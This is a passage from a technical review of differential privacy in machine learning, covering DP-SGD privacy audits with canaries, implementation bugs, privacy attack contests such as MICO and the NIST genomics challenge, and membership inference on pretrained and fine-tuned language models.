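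Still, 8% is a high limit for a guarantee. If half of the candidates were members, about 99% of the accusations made by an attack that reached the limit would be correct. A patient in the clinic's data could reasonably want stronger protection.

The argument from measured protection does not depend on ε being 8. Aerni and colleagues' models leaked little at ε above 3,000, but only experiments support that finding, and a better attack could overturn it. At ε = 8, a developer has both experimental evidence and a weak limit on leakage that no future attack can break. At ε = 1, the limit is strong enough to rely on by itself, but the accuracy of De and colleagues' deep network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, falls from 81.4% at ε = 8 to 56.8%.

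## Privacy audits that test the guarantee

A proven ε applies to DP-SGD as the proof describes it, but the developer's code may contain a mistake that breaks the guarantee. Even correct code may leak much less than the proof allows. Researchers investigate both possibilities with privacy audits, in which they attack the training procedure and calculate the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. If this ε exceeds the one the developer claims, the claim is false.

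### From an attack to a lower bound

The auditor first picks a canary, a record whose presence in the training data should be easy to detect. The classic audit then has four steps:

1. Train many models with the canary in the training data and equally many without it, using new randomness each time.
2. Run a membership test for the canary on every model.
3. Calculate the TPR from the models trained with the canary and the FPR from the others.
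4. Convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

An ordinary attack tests many records on one model, whereas this audit tests one record on many models, because DP limits how one record can change the distribution of training results. Step 4 turns the DP limit on every attack around. If TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose a clinic trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it. The test flags the canary in 200 of the models that trained on it and in 10 of the others. The TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1%, so if δ is small enough to ignore, ε seems to be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. But the FPR estimate is based on only ten false detections, and another 1,000 models trained without the canary might easily have given six or fifteen.

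Auditors usually correct for chance with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates that are compatible with a count. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error in each rate. The true TPR could then be as low as 17.6% and the true FPR as high as 1.83%, which gives

ε ≥ ln(0.176 / 0.0183) ≈ 2.26.

If the clinic had claimed ε = 2, the auditor could reject the claim at this confidence level. The result would be compatible with a claim of ε = 4 but would not confirm it, since a better canary or test might have found more leakage. With 10,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound would rise to about 2.76.

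The number of trained models limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish, even if the attack never makes a mistake. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculate that with 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, such an attack gives a bound of only 4.54. By the same method, an auditor would need about 16,000 models of each kind to get a bound of 8.

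### Canaries that survive clipping

Jagielski and colleagues audited small models trained with DP-SGD on simplified versions of three standard data sets. They found that ordinary records make poor canaries. On the shopping records, a standard membership attack gave a lower bound on ε of 0.04 for a neural network with a proven ε of 4. Clipping also removed most of the effect of images with an odd pattern and a wrong label.

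They therefore looked for the direction in which the training records vary least and placed the canary along it. Few other records push the model in that direction, so the canary's effect stands out even after clipping. This raised the bound on the shopping model from 0.04 to 0.46. They inserted up to eight copies of the canary and divided the result by the number of copies, because a group of k records can have up to k times the ε of one record.

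Their highest bounds for private models came when every model started training from the same parameters. On two classes of clothing images, they measured at most 1.9 for a proven ε of 8. With the usual random starting parameters, they measured at most 0.53. The DP-SGD proof does not account for random starting parameters, so they may provide some protection that the proven ε leaves out.

### Attackers with more access

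The DP-SGD proof allows for a much stronger attacker than one who adds a few records and queries the finished model. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested a range of attackers on models trained on handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 2. The strongest attacker saw the model after every step and inserted gradients they had chosen. Against this attacker, the measured ε matched the proven one. Nobody can therefore prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD without further assumptions about the attacker or the data. The measured ε was much lower for more realistic attackers.

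The match depended on an extreme data set containing only the canary. On CIFAR-10, with a proven ε of 8, the same kind of attacker reached a measured ε below 1. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that much of this gap came from how auditors calculated the bound.

An (ε, δ) pair is close to DP-SGD's real trade-off curve only at very low error rates, which auditors rarely observe. At ordinary error rates, even the best possible attack gives a small ε. If the auditor assumes a Gaussian trade-off curve, any pair of rates gives a useful bound on μ:

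μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

With the clinic's cautious rates of 17.6% and 1.83%, μ is at least 1.16, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.2 at δ = 0.00001. The earlier calculation gave an ε of 2.26 from the same 2,000 models. The higher figure is valid only if the procedure's trade-off curve is close to Gaussian.

The 2023 audit also collects many observations from each training run, so it needs two runs instead of thousands. At every step, the auditor computes one noisy gradient with a canary and one without it. The canary is an artificial gradient that is zero except in one entry, which equals the clipping norm C. In the noisy gradients, this entry is centered near C with the canary and near zero without it. The auditor estimates the leakage per step from these observations, then uses a privacy accountant to calculate ε for the whole run.

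For a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 8, the audit estimated ε at 5.8 using Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.1 using a Bayesian calculation that needs fewer observations. The results were similar on the shopping records and on images made of random pixels, so this attacker does not need an unusual data set.

### Auditing in a single run

A developer who can train a large model only once cannot use even a two-run audit. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single run instead of many runs. The auditor flips a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains one model, and gives each canary a membership score. The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

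If δ is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). The guesses are not independent, since they all come from the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can still compare the number of correct guesses with what independent guesses of this accuracy would produce. If there are too many correct guesses, the claimed ε is too low.

One audit of CIFAR-10 models used 5,000 canary gradients and had access to every training step. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, it measured 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The table compares the audits at ε = 8.

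| Audit | Data | What the auditor inserts | What the auditor sees | Models trained | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, fixed starting parameters | Clothing images, two classes | Up to eight copies of a crafted image | Final model | 1,000, plus 1,000 to choose the threshold | 1.9 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | One crafted gradient | Every step | 2 | 5.8 or 7.1 |
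| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | One blank or mislabeled image | Final model | 2,000 | About 1.6 |
| Steinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 crafted gradients | Every step | 1 | 3.5 |

The two 2023 studies often chose the threshold or number of guesses that gave the best result on the same data, so their real confidence is slightly lower than the stated 95%.

Part of the shortfall in the one-run audit is due to the method itself. Steinke and colleagues show this with an idealized example of 100,000 canaries, in which Gaussian noise gives a true ε of 4.38. The best bound is only 2.68, from 1,510 guesses of which 1,439 are right. δ allows for rare failures, and a valid bound has to account for the chance that one such failure could expose many canaries at once in a single run. The true ε would be as low as 2.68 only if δ were 393 times as large.

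The canaries also affect one another, because each one changes the model used to score all the others. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a vaccine trial in which one person's vaccination also protects others. Steinke and colleagues' bound allows for such dependence. But treating the TPR from a one-run experiment as the risk to a single patient requires a further assumption, such as that no single record changes the trained model much.

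### Better canaries

Researchers have since tried to learn more from a single run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) calculates how a small change to each pixel of the canary images would affect the result of the whole training run, then adjusts the pixels to make the canaries easier to detect. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) improves the test instead. LiRA uses many shadow models to learn how hard each canary is. A one-run audit cannot do this, but it can use quantile regression to predict a separate threshold for each canary.

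*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) applies a Gaussian model to the evidence from all training steps together and reports a clear improvement over earlier one-run methods. A similar change helped the two-run audit, and both have the same weakness because their results depend on an assumption about the procedure.

The choice of canary can determine whether an auditor finds any leakage. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports an experiment on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned with a noise multiplier σ of about 0.004, which is far too little noise for a useful guarantee. Only synthetic canaries exceeded the experiment's detection threshold of 75% TPR at 25% FPR. An auditor using only the other canaries could have mistaken this model for a fairly private one.

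### Faulty implementations

Auditors have found errors in DP software. In 2022, Tramèr and others audited a published implementation of DP-SGD by Stevens and others, using only black-box access. They showed that it leaked much more than its reported ε allowed, according to a 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) explains how a small mistake can break a privacy guarantee, using another author's attempt to refine DP-SGD. The correct procedure clips each gradient to a maximum norm of C and then divides by the batch size, but the faulty one divides before clipping. Suppose C = 1 and a batch has 250 records. Under the correct procedure, no record can change the average by more than 1/250, or 0.004, and the developer sets the noise accordingly. Under the faulty one, a gradient with norm 3 has norm 0.012 after the division, so clipping leaves it unchanged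 and it has three times the permitted influence. A gradient with norm 250 would have 250 times the permitted influence. The audit's lower bound on ε exceeded the claimed value at every privacy setting tested.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues deliberately built errors into DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27 for a single step:

- **Clipping after averaging.** The code clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each record's gradient. Every audit method detected this, but the older ones gave bounds below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The Gaussian method gave a bound above 35.
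- **Repeated noise.** The random number generator had only 100 possible starting values, so only 100 different noise vectors could occur. The Gaussian method detected the error, while the methods based on an (ε, δ) pair missed it. A similar mistake had appeared in the official example code of JAX, Google's machine learning library, which reused a random seed for different groups of parameters.
- **Too little noise.** The Gaussian method detected the error when the true ε was 1.57. The older methods missed it even at 2.17.

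This kind of audit can still miss errors, because the auditor measures single steps and relies on the accountant for the rest. Nasr and colleagues say, for example, that it would probably not detect code that chose batches in a biased way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) therefore argues that a good audit should use little compute, cover the whole procedure and give a bound close to the true ε. None of the audits in the table does all three. The 1,000-model audits cover the whole procedure but use a great deal of compute and give low bounds. The two-run audit uses little compute and gives a nearly exact bound, but it covers only single steps.

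An end-to-end audit also does not identify the faulty line of code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes automatic tests that check the components of a DP library for errors whenever the code changes. Code review can find problems too. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that recent versions of Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library, divide the noisy gradient by the average batch size rounded down to a whole number. The analysis by Abadi and colleagues treats this divisor as fixed, but it depends on the number of records, so removing one can change it.

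### When only the final model is public

Most developers release only the finished model, for which the measured ε is usually far below the proven one. In the 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 models with a blank or mislabeled image and 1,000 without it, all with a proven ε of 8, and measured an ε of about 1.6. They measured a much lower ε with a smaller network and on the shopping records, where the models were less than 50% accurate. They found no leakage on random images.

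One explanation is that the proof is too pessimistic here because it assumes an attacker with much more access. The random-image result fits this explanation, since the attacker who saw every step measured 7.1 on the same kind of data. A network that learns very little from its data may also reveal very little about any one record. But Ertan and van Dijk's simple linear model, described earlier, leaked almost as much through its final parameters as the proof allowed.

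The other explanation is that the attacks are still weak. Steinke and colleagues found that one-run audits of the final model worked worse when the training data contained more ordinary records, and said that either explanation could account for this. They also found that too few canaries gave too little evidence and too many exceeded what the model could memorize. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) tests models with adversarial examples to try to get a higher bound.

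Past audits are a reason not to rely on the gap between measured and proven ε. For an attacker who sees every step of CIFAR-10 training with a proven ε of 8, the measured ε rose from below 1 in 2021 to at least 5.8 in 2023 because researchers found a better way to measure it. The measured lower bound for the final model may also rise. Real networks probably leak less than the worst case, but nobody knows how much less, and a developer who reports 1.6 as the model's ε is presenting a lower bound as a guarantee.

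Audits can also show that a suspected source of protection is weak. Nasr and colleagues trained models with clipping but no noise and attacked only the final models. Depending on the clipping norm, they measured an ε of 23 to 41, and the highest value they could have measured with 2,000 models was 44. Clipping by itself therefore gave these canaries almost no protection. The DP-SGD models that did well in Aerni and colleagues' re-test also had a little noise, which may have mattered more than one would expect from their very large ε.

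A low audit result does not show that a model is safe for the people in its data. Jagielski and colleagues consider it hopeless to anticipate every future attack. They compare auditing to codebreaking, where failed attempts give some confidence in a cipher but never prove it secure. Jälkö and colleagues point out that real records can also be more vulnerable than the canaries, so a clinic whose audit finds nothing may still have a patient whose record an attacker could detect in the training data.

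## The SAILS program, contests and red-team exercises

Researchers chose their own targets in the audits and re-tests described so far. A government or company can also organize this work by setting defenders a common task or inviting outsiders to attack finished models. IARPA planned SAILS as a large-scale common task for defenders.

### What IARPA asked for

IARPA posted the draft announcement for SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), IARPA-BAA-19-02, on December 11, 2018, and asked companies and universities to comment by January 31, 2019. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*, IARPA considered attacks on privacy particularly damaging because organizations increasingly train models on sensitive data. It wanted developers to be confident that a trained model would not reveal that data. SAILS targeted both membership inference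 and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data, such as a recognizable face, from the model.

The defenses had to work for speech, text and images, and against attackers with black-box or white-box access. Teams could change the training procedure, the model's architecture, or the processing of its inputs and outputs. The protected model also had to stay accurate and be quick to train and use. IARPA planned to use published attacks to compare the results with the best existing baselines in each field.

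Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* describes a 24-month program with four six-month competition rounds, starting in November 2019. Teams would deliver their defenses in software containers, which run the same way on any computer. IARPA could then run each defense itself instead of relying on the team's own figures.

Many defenses published since would have had trouble meeting these conditions. MemGuard and other defenses that only mask the outputs do not work against white-box access, so they would have failed half of the test. MemGuard's search for noise also slows each prediction. SELENA takes many times as long to train as an ordinary model. DP-SGD does not slow predictions, but it lowers accuracy and slows training. The speech requirement would have been new, since the experiments described so far used images, text and tables of personal records.

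The plan's weak point was its reliance on published attacks. The attacks available in December 2018, from Shokri and colleagues, Yeom and colleagues, and *ML-Leaks*, mostly detect average overfitting. A team could have done well against them with a strong L2 penalty, which may leave unusual records exposed. Carlini and colleagues published LiRA in December 2021, the month SAILS was due to end. Four rounds would have let IARPA add new attacks during the program, but only as fast as researchers developed them.

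### What became of the program

IARPA scheduled a Proposers' Day, a briefing for potential applicants, for February 26, 2019, in the Washington area. It was to precede the formal calls for proposals, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019). MeriTalk quotes IARPA as saying that SAILS aimed to establish "a science of security for privacy vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence systems."

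SAILS does not appear to have gone any further. No formal call for proposals, award notice, list of funded teams or published result has turned up, and no known research paper acknowledges funding from the program. Contract records may contain an unannounced award, but without one there is no reason to believe that SAILS ran, or to credit any defense to it. IARPA announced SAILS alongside TrojAI, a program to detect hidden malicious behavior in models. TrojAI had a formal call for proposals in U.S. Army Contracting Command's *TrojAI* (2019), and its awards and results are public. It continued beyond its planned two years, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*.

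In April 2019, IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, told a conference that the agency would publish a draft later that year for a program to protect people whose photographs had been used to train facial recognition tools. Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019) does not name the program. SAILS already had a draft by then, so Dixon may have meant a revised version of it or a different program.

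Dixon also said that IARPA had not seen much research in this area. Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta (2019), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gave a similar impression in their talk *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities*. They described six ways a model can leak its training data, including membership inference, and called their own list of remedies "distressingly shallow". They advised developers to learn about differential privacy, specifically PATE and DP-SGD, and to think carefully before returning anything more than a label. They also warned against using other people's training code, which can hide records in digits of the parameters that barely affect the predictions.

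### MICO

Microsoft ran a contest for attackers, the Membership Inference Competition (MICO), in the winter of 2022–23. It provided models that classify images, text and shopping records. For each kind of data, some models were trained without DP, some with a loose DP guarantee and some with a tighter one. Contestants had white-box access to every model and received a list of candidate records, half of them members. They also had practice models whose members they knew, which could serve as shadow models.

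Microsoft ranked the MICO entries by TPR at an FPR of 10%, which is much more lenient than the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend. If an attack finds 30% of members at an FPR of 10%, and the pool has 99 non-members for each member, only about 3% of the records it flags are members. An attack could therefore rank highly in MICO without being able to identify any member with confidence.

The lenient FPR is easier to measure, since a 10% rate takes only a few dozen non-members per model, whereas 0.1% takes thousands. But it also makes a DP guarantee look weak, because the guarantee permits a higher TPR at a higher FPR. For a procedure with a Gaussian trade-off curve, an ε of 4.4 at δ = 0.00001 limits the TPR to 39% at an FPR of 10% and to 1.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. At the same δ, an ε of 10 limits it to 76% and 14%, respectively. A contest scored at 10% can thus show that DP makes the average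 record harder to detect, but it reveals little about whether an attacker can be nearly certain about one patient.

### The UK–US prize challenges

The British and American governments' privacy prize challenges, which began in 2022, tested whole systems instead of finished models. Teams built systems for federated learning, in which several organizations, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model, or changes to it, to a central server. One task was to detect financial crime using data from several banks, and the other was to forecast who would catch an infectious disease.

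Separate red teams, which act as attackers to find weaknesses, attacked the finalists' finished systems, and the results counted toward the final ranking. The designers therefore had reason to expect attacks they had not chosen, and the attackers had no stake in the defense. The red teams had more to examine in federated learning than in a single model, because the server or another client may have access to intermediate results that an outsider never receives.

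The data in both tasks were synthetic, so the organizers could share them freely without putting any real person at risk. But the test is less informative about the most exposed people, because synthetic records may not include the mislabeled, ambiguous and very rare cases that Aerni and colleagues found easiest to detect. The organizers also judged accuracy, efficiency and privacy together. This is closer to the choice a developer faces than a single-score contest would be, but it makes it harder to tell how much any one defense contributed.

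### The NIST genomics challenge

NIST, the US standards agency, held a red-team event on genetic data in 2025. In the main task, four clients each trained a model to predict which of four colors a soybean's seed coat would be from 125,767 gene variants. A second task used dog breeds as a stand-in for human genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026), written by the entrant with the highest total score in the membership inference track, describes the event but covers only the soybean task.

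The attacker was the central server, which could query each client's model and knew its training settings. NIST also supplied complete records of three kinds. "Relevant" records might have been in a client's training data, "external" records were not, and the attacker had to say where each of 73 "challenge" records belonged. The entry also assumed that Client 4 colluded with the server and revealed which records were its own.

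Each client's model came in three versions: one with no DP, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10, both with δ = 0.00001. All three trained for 100 epochs, which causes strong overfitting when there are few records and many gene variants. The model without DP also used batch normalization and a different training algorithm, so some of the difference in leakage may come from these changes rather than from the DP noise.

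#### The attack

For LiRA, the attacker would have had to train shadow models, but there were at most 95 relevant records for any client. The entry instead combined several weak attacks:

1. The attacker queries a client's model with the relevant and external records and trains seven standard attack classifiers on the confidence scores and correct labels. The classifiers treat every relevant record as a member, although for Client 4 only 13 of 23 were.
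2. For Client 4, whose members the attacker knows, the attacker collects each record's seven membership probabilities and its loss. A final classifier learns to predict membership from these eight numbers.
3. For each of the other three clients, the attacker adjusts the final classifier with that client's external records, which are all non-members.
4. The attacker assigns a challenge record to the client with the highest membership probability, if that probability is high compared with the client's other results and at least 1.5 times the average over the three clients. Otherwise the attacker answers "none".

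During the contest, de Carvalho Bertoli settled unclear cases in the last step by eye and wrote the fixed rule afterwards. The seven classifiers came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software that NIST lists, along with MICO, in *Resources*, its directory of attack tools and earlier work for participants.

#### The results

The table shows how many of the 73 challenge records each entry placed correctly. According to de Carvalho Bertoli, random assignment would get about 26% right, or 19 records.

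| Entry | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 39 | 28 | 18 |
| Best of the seven others | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Worst of the seven others | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Against the unprotected models, the combined attack clearly beat every other entry, including a simpler one by the same author that came second with 22. At ε = 200 it probably still did better than guessing, since it got 28 right, which would be unusual when guessing gets 19 on average. But its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, and with so few records, the fall from 39 to 28 is also less certain than it looks. At ε = 10, no entry did noticeably better than guessing.

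The paper also reports that the final classifier was right 90.8% of the time on Client 4's records. Only 13 of those 116 records were members, so an attacker who always answered "non-member" would be right 88.8% of the time, just two percentage points less.

A more useful test on the same 116 records counts the members an attack finds when it may wrongly label only a few of the 103 non-members as members. An FPR of at most 1% allows one such error, and an FPR of at most 3% allows three. The comparison attack scores each record by its loss relative to the average and spread of the losses on the external records.

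| Model | Combined attack, one false accusation | Loss attack, one false accusation | Combined attack, three | Loss attack, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The unprotected model exposed nearly all of these members to a simple attack, and the loss alone worked better at the strictest setting. At ε = 200, the loss attack found almost no members, while the combined attack still found about a third. An auditor who tried only the loss attack would have judged that model much safer than it was. De Carvalho Bertoli attributes the difference to the seven classifiers, which process the same noisy scores in different ways and make partly different mistakes, so the final classifier can recover information that a single threshold loses.

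The paper calls the loss attack a version of LiRA, but the attack trains no shadow models and uses one distribution of losses for all records instead of one for each record. The result therefore does not show that LiRA fails at ε = 200. It is also based on only 13 members of the one client whose data the attacker already knew, so each member counts for 7.7 percentage points.

#### What it says about DP

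De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that DP alone may be insufficient against attacks that combine several signals. The ε = 200 result weakly supports this, because a guarantee with ε = 200 rules out practically nothing. The attack showed only that this amount of noise was too small for this model.

At ε = 10, the attacks identified none of the 13 members, which looks better for DP than the guarantee itself. If the trade-off curve is close to Gaussian, an ε of 10 would still allow a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%. But 13 members are too few to establish that the leakage was close to zero. If the true TPR were 20%, the attacks would still identify none of them about 5% of the time.

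The more serious problem is that models with this guarantee may not be useful. De Carvalho Bertoli simulated the complete federated training over 50 rounds, with between 1 and 20 local epochs per round. Accuracy reached about 93% without DP and between 80% and 85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10 it ended between 16% and 47%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four seed colors. An attacker can infer little about the training records from a model that has learned almost nothing about seed color.

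The sharp loss is unsurprising because accuracy under DP depends heavily on the number of records, and each soybean client had few. NIST tested no settings between ε = 10 and ε = 200, so the experiment cannot show whether a model at ε = 30, for example, would have kept useful accuracy and resisted the attack.

### Independent attackers with limited time

Contests remove a conflict of interest that has misled this field before, as when Jia and colleagues tested their defense, MemGuard, only with attacks they had chosen themselves. Contestants earn a prize or a reputation by finding leaks. They also cannot choose their thresholds on the data used to score them, because the organizer keeps the membership labels secret.

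However, a contest reveals only the leakage that its best entry finds. In the NIST challenge at ε = 200, the best of the seven entries other than de Carvalho Bertoli's combined attack placed 21 records correctly, close to the 19 expected from guessing. Without the combined attack, NIST would have seen almost no sign of leakage at that setting. The weakest entries did much worse than guessing, so the number of participants is a poor measure of how thoroughly the models were tested.

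Contests also last weeks or months, while the important advances in attacks took years. Three years passed between *ML-Leaks* and LiRA, though both studied ordinary image classifiers that anyone could train. An attacker with a copy of a hospital's model could wait for better methods.

The organizer also decides what the attacker knows beforehand, which can make the attacker stronger than a real one in some ways and weaker in others. The NIST attacker had complete genetic records with correct labels and a colluding client, which few outsiders would have. But it had too few records to train shadow models, while a company or agency with its own large genetic database would have enough.

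Contestants attack the models they are given, so they cannot add records to the training data as Aerni and colleagues did to expose SELENA's weakness. An average score over ordinary records also gives them little reason to look for the few most exposed people. An organizer could address both problems by planting canaries suited to each defense before training and scoring attacks on those canaries separately.

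## Language models, image generators and deployed systems

The contests used small models trained for many passes over their data. Developers usually pretrain a large language model for about one pass over a huge collection of text, and many then fine-tune it for several passes over a much smaller collection. Pretraining usually leaks much less about each record than fine-tuning does.

### Pretrained language models

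At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker who sees these probabilities can calculate the model's average loss on the text and use it as a membership score, as with a classifier. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this loss attack and four refinements. All four try to correct for the fact that some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them:

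- Subtract the loss under another language model, called a reference model.
- Divide the loss by the text's size after compression.
- Compare the loss with the losses on slightly altered copies of the text.
- Average only over the tokens that the model found least likely.

The targets were the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Their training data was the Pile, a public collection that includes Wikipedia, research papers and computer code from GitHub. The Pile has a separate test portion, so Duan and colleagues could draw members and non-members from the same sources. No attack on any of the models reached an AUC of 0.6, except on GitHub code. TPR at an FPR of 1% was also close to that of random guessing.

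The table gives results for the largest model. Overlap is the average share of seven-word sequences in a non-member text that also occur in the training data.

| Source | Overlap | Best AUC, ordinary non-members | Best AUC, non-members with at most 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| ArXiv papers | 39.3% | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central papers | 41.0% | 0.559 | 0.792 |
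| GitHub code | 76.9% | 0.690 | 0.908 |

The overlap is one reason the attacks do badly. People quote one another, and papers in a field repeat the same phrases, so the model has already trained on much of a typical "non-member". Attacks do better on non-members without this overlap (last column), but Duan and colleagues warn against testing on such texts because they differ from the training data in ways unrelated to membership. Overlap cannot explain the differences between sources, since GitHub has the most overlap and the highest AUC.

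The other reason is how pretraining works. When a model goes through its data once, each training step slightly lowers the loss on a new batch, and thousands of later steps partly undo the effect. The training data also contains far more text than the parameters could store, so the model mostly learns patterns that many texts share.

Duan and colleagues found evidence for this in copies of the Pythia models saved during training. Attack success rose quickly over the first few thousand steps and then fell as the models trained on more text. Texts from the most recent steps were noticeably easier to detect. In another family of models, trained on web text, attack success rose steadily with the number of passes over the training data.

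Some texts remain exposed even when attacks do poorly on average. If a passage occurs hundreds of times in the data, the model trains on it hundreds of times even in a single pass. Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents from the training data lowered attack success. Rare texts are also exposed, because few other texts help the model predict them, so a low loss on a rare text probably comes from training on it. The ordinary Gemma models that Google compared with VaultGemma all reproduced some training passages, although each had trained on trillions of tokens.

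These five attacks are also fairly weak, since none uses more than one reference model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) ran LiRA on models with 10 million to one billion parameters, training the reference models on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. If the scores of members and non-members followed two equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.7 would mean a TPR of only about 0.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, nine times the rate from guessing.

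Nobody has run such an attack on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the result may not carry over. Leakage grew with model size in Duan and colleagues' tests, where the AUC of the reference-model attack on Wikipedia rose from 0.515 with 160 million parameters to 0.579 with 12 billion. But larger models usually also train on more text, which reduces leakage.

### Benchmarks that measured dates

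Several earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7 on pretrained language models. Outside researchers rarely know what a company trained on, so these studies treated older texts, which the company had almost certainly used, as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members.

Duan and colleagues reproduced this design with Wikipedia, using articles from before March 2020 as members and articles created from August 2023 onward as non-members. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of the reference-model attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Newer articles mention events and terms absent from the model's training data, so its loss on them is higher, and the attack was mainly recognizing new articles. Duan and colleagues could not recreate the earlier studies exactly, so they do not claim that dates explain the whole difference. Das, Zhang and Tramèr made a similar point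 in 2024 with "blind" attacks, which use only the text. On several published benchmarks, these outperformed attacks that query the model.

Even and colleagues treat this as a familiar problem in medical statistics. Training on a record corresponds to giving a patient a drug, and the membership score to the patient's later health. Retraining a model many times with and without randomly chosen records is like a randomized trial. Testing a finished model on old and new texts is like comparing people who chose to take the drug with people who did not, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

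Medical researchers correct for such differences by weighting, and Even and colleagues do the same. They train a simple classifier to guess from a text alone, without the target model, whether it belongs to the member or non-member group. If π is the probability that the classifier gives to "member", each non-member gets the weight

π / (1 − π).

Non-members that look like members then count for more. Suppose there are 1,000 members, 800 in an old style and 200 in a new one, and 1,000 non-members, 200 in the old style and 800 in the new one. The model has memorized nothing, but its score is 0.60 for any old-style text and 0.40 for any new-style text. The average score is 0.56 for members and 0.44 for non-members, which looks like leakage. With the weights, each old-style non-member counts four times and each new-style one a quarter. This raises the non-members' average to 0.56, and the apparent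 leakage disappears.

Even and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew the correct result. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with other Biden-era titles as non-members. In another test, the uncorrected TPR of an attack on a model trained with DP-SGD was higher than the model's DP guarantee allows for any attack, so the measurement had to be wrong. The corrected TPR stayed within the limit.

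When applied to the largest Pythia model, the correction removed most of the signal on ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central texts, where the members and non-members in the test differed most. Such differences may account for some of the high AUC on GitHub in other studies.

The correction works only if members and non-members partly resemble each other. If every non-member mentions an event from 2025 and no member does, no weighting can make the groups comparable. Even where the correction works, it measures only the average leakage for a group of texts, because nobody can observe what the same model would have done without one particular text.

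### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning recreates the conditions under which attacks on classifiers succeed, because the model makes several passes over a few thousand records. In *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, to fine-tune the language model Qwen3-1.7B on blog posts for ten passes. They trained separate versions to predict the blogger's gender, age and star sign. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.663 for gender, 0.730 for age and 0.832 for star sign.

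The star-sign model probably leaked most because a blog post contains almost no information about its author's star sign. The model can learn the right answer for a post only by memorizing it, much as a classifier has to memorize a mislabeled canary. A company that fine-tunes a model on records with noisy or arbitrary labels may cause the same leakage by accident.

Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on the records it is trained on, and attacks detect this drop. SOFT, a defense that Zhang, Cheng and others published in 2025, replaces the records that influence the model most with paraphrases before fine-tuning. The developer chooses how much to rewrite, giving up some quality for more protection. Its creators reported much lower attack success on texts from six fields, with little loss in the model's performance.

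Duan and colleagues' experiments suggest why paraphrasing defeats the usual attacks. They replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with tokens of similar meaning. A loss attack whose threshold was set to flag 10% of genuine non-members then flagged only 2.5% of the reworded ArXiv members and 2.3% of the reworded Wikipedia members. After rewording, members were less likely to have a loss low enough to be flagged than text the model had never trained on.

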